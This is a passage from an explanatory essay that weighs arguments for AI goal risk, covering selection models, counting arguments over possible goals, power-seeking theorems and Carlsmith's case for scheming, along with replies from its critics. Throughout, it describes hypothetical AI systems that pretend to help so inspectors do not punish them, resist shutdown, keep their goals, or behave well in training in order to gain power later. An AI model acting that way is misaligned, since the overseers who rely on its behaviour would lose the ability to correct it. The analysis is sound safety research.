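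A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations. Its evolution would then be faster, but also less like the blind process that made animals selfish. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Their point also applies to the argument about motives, because real AI systems could be partly under human control, as house cats are.

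### Two models of selection in AI populations

Two mathematical papers from November 2026 examine which behaviours selection would favour under stated conditions. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model families of AI systems whose copies can either spend all their resources on making more copies or give up a fraction *c* to help people. Each training cycle has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hits every copy in a family at once. People can repair copies after a shock and may favour the helpful ones.

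In the simplest version, people repair only helpful copies, and no copy can recover without them. Suppose that a share *f* of a family's copies are helpful. After a shock the family's size is proportional to *f*, while in a normal cycle its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Growth compounds over many cycles, so selection favours the family with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

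This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when every copy helps if *p*/*c* is more than 1. If shocks come in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, selection favours a family in which 20% of the copies help. Helpfulness survives because it protects the family against shocks, although no system in the model cares about people or plans to earn their favour.

The insurance loses its value if families can repair themselves. With the same numbers, selection favours no help once a family's own capacity for repair reaches about 20% of what people provide. Selection also favours no help if people direct their repairs to the right kind of copy less than about 86% of the time, even when families cannot repair themselves.

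Punishing unhelpful systems works only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty reduces growth by between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, selfish copying still gives faster growth. A stronger one favours pretence, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake, while successful pretenders always escape punishment.

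Lo and Zhao also assume that AI systems which spend their resources on copying themselves reduce human population growth. On that assumption, an AI population that can grow quickly without human help may eventually drive people to extinction, even if selection still favours some helpfulness. A population that depends entirely on human repair cannot do so, because it becomes more fragile as people decline. Since the harm to people is assumed, these results are not evidence that real AI systems would cause it. Lo and Zhao also treat copies of one system as acting independently, and they describe the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

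Brennan and colleagues study a choice between completing a task and following a rule. In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. All copies face the same conditions, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce. A family that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the fastest-growing family, 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for a copy that always does the task.

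This result depends on all the copies facing the same conditions. If each copy faced its own independent conditions, the family that always did the task would grow fastest. That family also does best in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, including tasks that people would never want done.

Some agents in the model also learn from experience. Suppose that people have rewarded these agents 100 times for following the rule in some situation, and the agents then move to an environment that rewards only the task. Half of the copies will break the rule after about 100 further encounters with that situation. But an inspector who checks one copy at each encounter will more likely than not have seen a violation by the twelfth check.

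Both papers support Boudry and Friederich's view that the results of selection depend on what the environment rewards. They also show that human control is not enough if people reward the wrong thing or cannot tell helpful systems from those that only pretend to help. But neither paper shows that a *desire* for power would evolve. Lo and Zhao use "self-directed" to mean systems that spend their resources on copying themselves, and the agents in the other paper's model choose only between a task and a rule.

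### What the human case can explain

Natural selection explains well why people want survival and status for their own sake. Someone who has finished her life's work usually still wants to live, and people compete for titles that bring them nothing else. The robot in the coffee example, by contrast, has no reason to protect its off switch once it has delivered the coffee. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone need not give a machine an inborn fear of death or a desire for status. A language model might still pick up some version of these motives from human writing, which is full of them.

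The human case cannot show that machines will lack reasons to protect themselves or acquire resources, because such reasons can come from whatever goal a machine has. Similarly, a mother may take her medicine because her children need her, whether or not she is afraid to die. The human case also cannot rule out motives that selection among AI systems might later favour.

The source of a motive also affects how hard it is to remove. Boudry notes that cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders started with wild animals that already had a strong survival instinct. AI developers don't start with such an animal, but if they build agents that pursue outcomes in the world, each new goal may give an agent another reason to avoid being switched off.

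## What it means to say that a random goal is unlikely to be benign

The evolutionary argument depends on one observed case, but another argument for goal risk doesn't need any. An AI system could in principle have any of an enormous number of goals, and very few of them would leave people alive and well if a powerful agent achieved them. A goal picked at random would therefore almost certainly not be benign. This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it.

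In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a map of all possible minds on which humans fill a tiny circle in one corner (quoted by the philosopher Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*). Bostrom has a similar picture, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the argument through the later writings of Yudkowsky and his institute, which include the claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

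A conclusion that strong requires both that benign goals be very rare among possible goals and that AI systems get their goals by something like a random draw. Whether training resembles such a draw is a separate question, and even the rarity of benign goals is harder to establish than it seems.

### From possible to unlikely

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which implies that both bad and benign goals are possible. Yudkowsky pointed out that if we consider every mind that a trillion bits can describe, the claim that at least one of them has some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be true. This gives us equally good reason to believe that some possible mind wants only paperclips and that another is devoted to human welfare.

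If infinitely many goals are benign and infinitely many are not, we cannot tell which kind is more common by counting them. Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, infinitely many sets of desires favour curing a disease over spreading it, and infinitely many favour the reverse.

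To say that benign goals are rare, we need a probability measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a share of a total of 1, and the orthogonality thesis does not supply one. Without one, the share could depend on the order in which we list the goals, as it does with whole numbers. Multiples of ten make up a tenth of the whole numbers in their usual order, but half of them if we list the same numbers as 10, 1, 20, 2, 30, 3 and so on, with a multiple of ten in every other place.

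### Bertrand's chords

The natural suggestion, to treat all goals alike, does not define a random choice of goal until we specify what counts as treating them alike. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand demonstrated this general problem with random choice in 1889.

Draw a circle with a radius of 1, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides and its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line that joins two points on the circle. If someone draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Each side passes the centre at a distance of 1/2, and chords get longer as they get closer to the centre, so the question is how likely the chord is to pass within 1/2 of the centre. Here are three ways to draw it:

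- **Pick two points on the circle.** Turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first point. The other two corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.
- **Pick a distance from the centre.** Choose a direction, then a point along the radius in that direction, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
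- **Pick the chord's midpoint.** Any point inside the circle other than the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer if its midpoint is inside a smaller circle with a radius of 1/2. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all the possibilities alike, but each spreads a different quantity evenly. The second spreads chords evenly by their distance from the centre, and the third spreads their midpoints evenly over the circle's area, which puts fewer chords near the centre. "At random" does not determine a probability unless we also know how the chord is drawn.

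The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended a single answer by arguing that it should stay the same if someone moves or enlarges the circle, which favours 1/2. Shackel argues that this does not resolve the paradox. Another proposal, the maximum entropy principle, is to choose the probabilities that assume least beyond what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, conclude that this does not resolve the paradox either.

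### Dividing the same goals in two ways

A simplified space of goals has the same problem. Each goal in it consists of yes-or-no answers to ten questions that matter to people, such as whether they stay alive and whether they stay free. A goal is benign only if all ten answers are right.

There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible lists of answers. If we treat the lists as equally likely, the probability of a benign goal is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But we could instead sort the goals by how many answers they get right, from 0 to 10. If we treat these eleven totals as equally likely, the probability is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Both methods cover every goal and neither includes a preference for people, yet the second makes a benign goal about 93 times as probable as the first.

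The two methods also differ on whether getting some answers right makes the others more likely to be right. The first, which counts 1,024 lists, treats the answers like ten flips of a fair coin, so a system with nine right answers still has only a 50% chance of getting the tenth right. In the second, the chance is 10 in 11, or about 91%. The second method could be more realistic, because one motive can settle several answers at once. An agent that cared about people would probably want them both alive and free, while an agent that did not care might get every answer wrong.

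### The principle of indifference

All these calculations rely on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The intuitive case for it is strong. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, notes that if we did not have equal reason to believe two possibilities, we would have more reason to believe one of them, which contradicts the assumption that we have no reason to favour either.

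However, we have to decide what the possibilities are. In one of Huemer's examples, Sue drives 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours. If we treat all durations as equally likely, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and the trip took less than an hour and a half if her speed was above about 67. If we treat all speeds as equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

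Some ways of dividing up the possibilities are clearly worse than others. If a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, someone might reason that it is a three, a four or something else, so it has a 1/3 chance of being a four and then a 1/2 chance of being a club, which gives the four of clubs a 1 in 6 chance. Nobody finds this as natural as 1 in 52. It would be the same kind of mistake to say that an AI's goal is either benign or not, and therefore has a 50% chance of being benign. But durations and speeds are both natural, as are the two ways of sorting goals.

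Philosophers disagree about how much of the principle of indifference to keep. Shackel holds that Bertrand's paradox refutes it as a general rule. Huemer thinks it should be restricted so that we spread probability evenly over whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. In that order, for example, causes come before their effects and parts before the whole.

Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that may hold red, blue and green ones, and turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it is not. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so we should give equal probability to the three colours, not to "on" and "off". The lamp therefore has a 1/3 chance of being on. The same rule gives an answer of 2/3 for Sue's trip, because her speed explains how long she took.

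In another of Huemer's examples, which is closer to the case of AI, scientists have created a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Because the physical state determines the feeling, Huemer gives each physical state equal probability, which makes the probability of pain 2.5%. Giving equal probability to pain, pleasure and neither would make it 1/3.

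An AI system's goal similarly depends on its weights, which result from its training. Under Huemer's restriction, we therefore should not spread probability evenly over goals. Spreading it evenly over the weights would not help much either, since, as Gyges observes, an untrained network with random weights produces nothing useful. The most basic facts we know about are the ones that determine the weights, such as the data, the rewards and the developers' decisions. We know a good deal about those, so we have less need for the principle of indifference.

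The restriction does not settle every case. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson doubts that it settles the case of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all face areas are, and neither length nor area seems to explain the other. Huemer himself accepts that we often do not know which level of explanation is the most basic.

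Treating every detailed possibility as equally likely also makes it impossible to learn from experience. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If each of the others could be black or white and we treat every combination of colours as equally likely, the probability that all 1,000 are black is less than 1 in 10<sup>270</sup>. If we instead treat every possible *number* of black ravens as equally likely, as in the second way of sorting goals, the probability is about 10%. Huemer argues that his restriction justifies a method like this second one, because a stable chance explains the individual results. Smithson objects that this assumes the chance is stable, although a process that changes tomorrow would fit the past results just as well.

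That dispute is unresolved, but it affects the random-goal argument. Someone who treats every detailed goal as equally likely has assumed, before looking at any AI system, that a system's good conduct in one matter is no evidence about its conduct in another.

### Whether benign goals are rare under almost any measure

Defenders of the argument can accept all of this but reply that the choice of measure may not matter much. Bertrand's three answers, for example, all lie between 1/4 and 1/2. If benign goals were extremely rare under every reasonable measure, we could call them rare without choosing one. They do seem to be rare under most measures not designed to favour people.

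One candidate measure gives simpler goals more weight. If we write each goal as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra bit, a goal that is 100 bits longer gets about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values, and a full account of human values would presumably be very long. Benign goals are therefore even less likely under this measure than under one that ignores length.

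The length of the program that specifies a goal depends on the programming language. In a language with one short command for "what these people would want on reflection", a benign goal could be very short, while the goal of counting the sand on a particular beach would need definitions of sand and of the beach. Such a language has a bias towards people built into it, as defenders will say, but a system that learned its concepts from human writing might well have the same bias.

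Defenders also compare a benign goal to a particular map of a planet. None of us has seen the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way, but we can be very confident that its map doesn't show Africa and South America. That map is one of a vast number of possibilities, and the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it. Defenders say that a benign goal is just as specific, so the burden is on anyone who expects an AI to have one.

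We are right to be confident about the map, both because there are so many possible maps and because coastlines result from countless accidents, which are very unlikely to happen the same way twice. But we also expect the unseen planet to be round, even though only a tiny share of the ways to arrange its rock would make a ball, because gravity pulls anything that large into roughly that shape. Until we know what produces an AI's goal, we cannot tell whether being benign is more like having a particular coastline or being round.

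Critics add that the claim about "almost any measure" repeats the original mistake. Just as counting goals required a measure over goals, counting measures requires a measure over measures. There are infinitely many measures of each kind, so "almost any" has no more fixed a meaning here than "at random" had for the chords.

In the toy example, someone who thought the two ways of sorting goals equally credible would average 0.1% and 9.1%, and give a benign goal a probability of about 4.6%. The smaller figure barely affects the average. Anyone who is 10% confident in a measure that makes benign goals as likely as not must give them a probability of at least 5%, however small the probability is on every other measure. Someone can therefore be quite unsure which measure is right and still think a benign goal unlikely, but to think it vanishingly unlikely they must be nearly certain that every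 measure giving benign goals a substantial probability is wrong.

Part of the defence is sound. A measure that makes benign goals common has to contain information about people, and whoever uses it should be able to explain where that information comes from. We would not expect to find it in a process that had no contact with human concerns, and Gyges agrees that training with no human values in its data or objective would produce few human-friendly traits. But developers do include human values in the data or objective, so a measure that describes their training should favour benign goals to some extent. That extent depends on the details of training and can't be determined by counting goals.

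### What the power-seeking theorems count

The argument also needs a reason to think that most goals outside the benign region are dangerous, and not merely odd. An agent that only wanted to count sand might leave everyone alone. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalizes part of this idea.

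They describe an agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. The power of a state is, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could go on to earn from there, taken over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average.

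A small example illustrates their main result. Suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, with one reward for each outcome. Switching off gets the highest reward in two of the six, and staying on is optimal in the other four.

If an assignment of rewards makes switching off the best choice, the proof swaps the rewards of "off" and "room A" to produce an assignment that makes staying on the best choice. Ignoring ties, at least half of the assignments must therefore favour staying on. In the theorems, "most" means at least half of the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states, and the result holds for every reward function.

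The share can be much larger. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, only one rearrangement in 1,001 would favour switching off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a bound of three quarters for one small environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best outcome for the player in the video game Pac-Man.

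These results rebut the claim that only a human-like instinct could make an agent avoid being switched off. But they count every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that avoiding bad kinds of power-seeking may still be hard.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the agent can be off with the lights on, dimmed or out, and we treat each as a separate state. There are now five outcomes, and switching off is best in three fifths of the rearrangements. A defender could sensibly object that the lighting is a trivial detail, but that objection relies on a judgement about which details goals are likely to depend on, and that judgement is not part of the theorems.

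The action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, if a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them, the long road keeps more options open but is worth taking only if the third town is the best.

The theorems concern optimal policies in environments with a finite set of states. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

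### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what such an agent would probably do. He assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much the agent wants it. Nobody knows these numbers, but each has the same expected value and is as likely to fall above it as below, and knowing one wouldn't help predict the others.

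The agent in this model can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating in order to seize more computers. On these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so it is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as taking it over.

When there are more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases, including one towards options that leave less to chance. An option with a single certain result can be anything from wonderful to awful, while the value of a gamble over many results averages out, so the gamble is seldom the best option.

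Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. Keeping them leads to the better of two outcomes, and changing them leads to a third. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times out of three.

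Gallow also finds a bias towards having more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of 25 others, there is only a 1 in 26 chance that it wants today's prize most.

Gallow shows that the last bias can favour risking death, even though it sounds like a drive to survive. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so random desires will usually favour one of those. He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". A person who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

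Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. That seems right for his model, but the result about pairs of options is less damaging to instrumental convergence than it looks. If nine out of ten possible plans begin with getting money, and each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with getting money.

Gallow's assumption of independence is also questionable. Under real goals, similar outcomes usually have similar values, and an agent that doesn't care about lighting would value all three ways of being off equally. The count would then favour staying on again. So Turner and colleagues and Gallow reach different emphases partly because they divide up outcomes differently, as in Bertrand's problem. Neither set of results is evidence that an actual AI system's goal is random, because both assume a random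 goal.

### How close to human values a goal must be

The share of goals that are benign depends on how we define "benign" as well as on the measure. In the toy example, a goal had to get all ten answers right. If eight are enough, the share rises from 0.1% to 5.5% when every list of answers is equally likely, and from 9% to 27% when every total number of right answers is equally likely.

Grace argues that the target is fairly large. Human values are a region rather than a point, because people differ and even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in different ways. A larger region around it contains values that would do little harm under ordinary incentives. Most people with cruel wishes do little harm because acting on them wouldn't benefit them. Grace expects this outer region to shrink as an agent becomes more capable, but not to disappear.

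Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, in the sense that leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For example, an AI that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People leave out whole components when they write a list from memory. She expects learning from many examples to produce smaller errors, unless training accidentally created a system that only pretended to share our values.

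Whether small differences between goals grow when a powerful agent pursues them, as the standard reply claims, depends on where the differences are. If they are small for every possible future, they stay small. Suppose people would rate every possible future from 0 to 100, and an AI's rating of each one is never off by more than 1 point. The AI picks the future it rates highest. However powerful the AI is, that future can be at most 2 points worse than the best one, because the AI can have overrated its choice by at most 1 point and underrated the best by at most 1.

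An AI can be dangerous even if it rates almost every option about the way people would. Suppose one option in a million is terrible for people but gets the AI's highest rating. An AI that considers 100 options at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such an option. One that considers ten million is almost certain to find one, and will then choose it. The two systems could have the same goals and behave the same way in ordinary tests.

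Grace's argument from the comparison with faces is stronger for AI systems that act much as their training examples did than for those that search widely for the best possible result. An image generator usually produces something similar to its training examples. An agent that looks for the highest-scoring option does something closer to searching for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, and such searches can turn up patterns that no person would see as a face.

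A goal can also be far from human values and still allow people to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people in them. An AI with a modest concern for human welfare might behave similarly.

How much a small concern for human welfare protects people depends on the form it takes. Imagine an agent that divides 100 units of resources between its own project and people, and gives people 1% of the weight. If it values each doubling of a share equally, it does best by leaving people 1 unit, which could be plenty if the total is vast. If it values each extra unit equally, it does best by giving its project all 100 units and people nothing, even though the weight on human welfare is still 1%.

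## Whether training picks goals in a way that resembles a random draw

Training doesn't pick an AI system's goal at random. It discards weights that score badly, so benign goals may be common among those that survive even if they are very rare among all possible goals. Almost every way of arranging car parts fails to make a car, as *Scheming AIs* points out, but factories still make cars. A counting argument about real systems has to show that most of the goals that would earn a high score in training are bad.

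### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith sets out an argument of this kind about scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing to gain power later for some other goal. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model will do well if its goal is to get gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins, all of which are fairly specific goals.

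But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over the whole future might also collect coins diligently, if it understood that developers retrain models that perform badly and expected a better chance to make paperclips later. The same is true of a model that wants staples. So if scheming is a good strategy, far more goals lead to high scores through scheming than without it.

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the *strict* version, high-scoring schemers outnumber other high-scoring models, so training will probably produce a schemer. In the *hazy* version, there are many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies on the hazy version, though he admits that it is informal and unprincipled. It is the basis for much of his estimate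 of about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

Carlsmith explains his doubts about the strict version with an example. Bob is going out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others. If he picks a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance that he eats Chinese food. If he chooses the cuisine first, and we know nothing about his tastes, the chance is closer to 50%. Training may likewise favour one *kind* of model, and then the number of models of each kind matters much less. Carlsmith still thinks the number matters somewhat. For example, he would give little weight to the idea that a model behaves well in order to get its developers a pay rise, because only one peculiar goal would lead to that.

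Even an enormous majority of schemers could disappear quickly. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal that fits. If each step of gradient descent halved that ratio, 100 steps would bring it down to one to one, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. However, a step can lower the ratio only if schemers score worse than other models.

Carlsmith thinks schemers would probably score slightly worse, because they have to work out that good behaviour serves their purposes and keep checking for a chance to escape. In his rough calculation, a network performs at most 10,000 steps of computation in a row for each input, and a schemer uses ten of them, or about 0.1%, for this reasoning. A schemer might save some capacity by having a simpler goal. But if a network uses 1% of its weights to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty,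 each concept takes up only a millionth of the network. On these numbers, the share of computation used for scheming is a thousand times the share of the network saved by a simpler goal. The comparison is loose, since time and storage are different resources, and Carlsmith does not claim it applies to any real model.

### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both versions with a parody. A network *generalises* if it gets new problems right, and *overfits* if it succeeds on its training problems but fails on others. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a network must compute something quite specific to generalise but can do almost anything on unseen problems if it overfits. By the strict argument's reasoning, training should therefore produce networks that overfit.

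For example, if we add two numbers that are each 0 or 1, there are four problems and three possible answers (0, 1 and 2), so there are 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, ways to assign an answer to every problem. Training on three of the problems rules out all but three of the 81. Those three give the same answers to the training problems and different answers to the fourth, and only one of them is addition.

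Belrose and Pope use a real case, in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. That makes 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> possible functions, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. The networks trained on 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of the possible functions get all 992 right.

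These functions can give any of the 19,999 answers to any problem outside the training set, so one picked at random has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a new problem right. Fewer than 1 in 10<sup>180,000,000</sup> of them would get more than half of the new problems right. Yet the networks generalised to problems they had not seen.

Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, as long as engineers adjust the training settings to the width. This also contradicts the counting argument, which implies that a larger network should generalise worse because it can compute more functions, most of them bad.

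The parody defeats the strict argument, which infers that training will probably produce a property because most of the functions that fit the data have it. This inference is bad, and here it is too far off for a small correction to fix. Whether the hazy argument also fails depends on why networks learn to add.

### Bad networks close to good ones

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can compute useless functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples, so these functions can't be left out of the count on the grounds that networks are unable to compute them. They changed the training objective to reward a network both for getting its training examples right and for getting a separate set of examples wrong. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. A network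 trained normally on the same kind of data got 98.5% right. The poisoned networks' weights were also close to those that normal training passed through, so gradient descent could easily have reached bad solutions but did not settle on them.

A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers do not fully understand the inductive bias of neural networks. One proposal, the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. If we can change a network's weights a good deal without changing its behaviour, many sets of weights produce that behaviour, and training is more likely to find one of them.

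Two papers support this. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduces a method for estimating how likely random weights are to land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays much the same. Poisoned networks had smaller regions than networks that generalised well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same pattern for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Poisoning there meant adding wrongly labelled examples, and an addition of about 3% was enough to shrink the region noticeably. The estimates are approximate, and the first paper calls for more research before anyone accepts or rejects a particular version of the hypothesis.

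If the volume hypothesis is right, training resembles a random draw from the sets of weights that fit the data, and each function's chance depends on how many of those sets compute it. Counting sets of weights could then have predicted that networks would learn to add. So the experiments that undermine the crude counting argument don't rule out a better one based on counting sets of weights.

### Counting programs instead of functions

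Evan Hubinger, who had himself used counting arguments for scheming, replied to Belrose and Pope that they had counted the wrong things. When a learner sees several points on a straight line, many programs draw the same line, because we can pad a short program with comments or unused code. This matters to the count even though there seems to be only one way to continue the line and countless ways to memorise the points and do something else elsewhere.

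Suppose every program is 100 bits long. If it takes 20 bits to draw the line, the other 80 can be anything, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs draw it. If it takes 60 bits to store the points, only 40 bits remain to determine what happens elsewhere, so 2<sup>40</sup> programs memorise them. Programs that draw the line are about a trillion times as common. Counting programs this way gives more weight to simple solutions, and so predicts that networks will generalise.

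Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that the corrected count still favours unintended goals. A program can contain the instruction "the goal is helpfulness", or it can contain only "the goal is" and then read whatever happens to be next in memory. The second kind takes fewer bits, so there are more programs like it, and nearly all of them end up with a goal that nobody chose.

Belrose and Pope object that a neural network looks nothing like the idealised search through programs that inspired such arguments. They also warn that if "simple" just means "easy to describe in a language that gives likely things short names", then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. Carlsmith raises a similar worry that, if simplicity alone decided the matter, a model trained only on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that was the simplest goal. He finds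 this hard to believe. A defender could reply that concepts become simpler for a model when training keeps using them, but this would also favour the intended goal, since training uses it constantly.

How much simplicity favors a goal depends on how closely training resembles a random draw. Any very capable model needs concepts of honesty, reward and human wishes, whatever its goal, so specifying the intended goal takes only a pointer to an existing concept. Carlsmith calculates that if a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a quadrillion, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights out of a trillion, and saving them would hardly affect a search for the highest score. But in a random draw among programs that fit the training data, a program that needs 50 fewer bits is 2<sup>50</sup> times as common.

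A schemer also needs machinery for long-term planning and deception, and 50 bits of extra machinery would cancel the advantage. Byrnes replies that the argument is about models that can already do both, so they have the machinery whether or not they scheme. He accepts that using it takes time, which counts against schemers, though perhaps only slightly. To settle this, we would need to know how much of the space of weights corresponds to schemers, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands that space well enough to say.

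### What the parody leaves standing

Carlsmith begins his own reply by extending the Bob example. Suppose Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he played golf last Saturday. If we had counted the options, we would have predicted the cinema. That mistake shouldn't make us confident that he avoids Chinese restaurants, the most common kind in town. A count can be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, even if it turns out wrong in a particular case.

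This is a fair point, but learning to add and acquiring a goal are related, because both result from the same training method. On a vast number of tasks, that method has produced a rare kind of solution. To use that record as evidence against scheming, a critic would have to name a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Doing well on new problems isn't such a property. An overfitting network fails on new problems, so testing exposes it, but a capable schemer with almost any goal would solve them because it would want to pass the test.

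Belrose and Pope suggest two better candidates. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which should make it hard for them to build the long chains of if-then steps that a schemer needs. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, but a schemer must switch from obedience to rebellion in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested.

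Neither tendency seems strong enough to rule out scheming. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can follow a much longer chain than its layers allow in one pass, though developers may be able to read the chain too. And useful models already change their whole answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question. These tendencies may make schemers less likely, but we would have to measure by how much.

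A further parody works less well. Belrose and Pope say that an overfitting network could give the same answer to every new problem, which is simpler than adding, so a preference for simplicity should also produce overfitting. Carlsmith answers, correctly, that getting all the training problems right and then switching to something else is not simple. Such a network would need to store 992 separate sums before it could give its constant answer.

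Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Their argument does not support a number that low. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but it does not show that scheming is very unlikely. Scheming could also arise for reasons unrelated to counting, for instance if developers unknowingly rewarded a model for deceiving them.

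*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes the middle position that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers train real systems. For example, of all the possible DNA sequences that would build an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would build a blob of brain. Yet it was not hard for selection to produce intelligent animals with legs, because legs were useful in so many environments. We do not know how hard it is to design training that makes sparing people as standard among AIs as legs are among intelligent animals.

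A commenter who defends counting arguments in the same discussion starts with an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. He raises it to about 20% for a network that has first learned from existing data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. He invented these figures for illustration, but in reasoning like this, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the adjustments for training rather than on the count.

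### Whether a network has a separate goal

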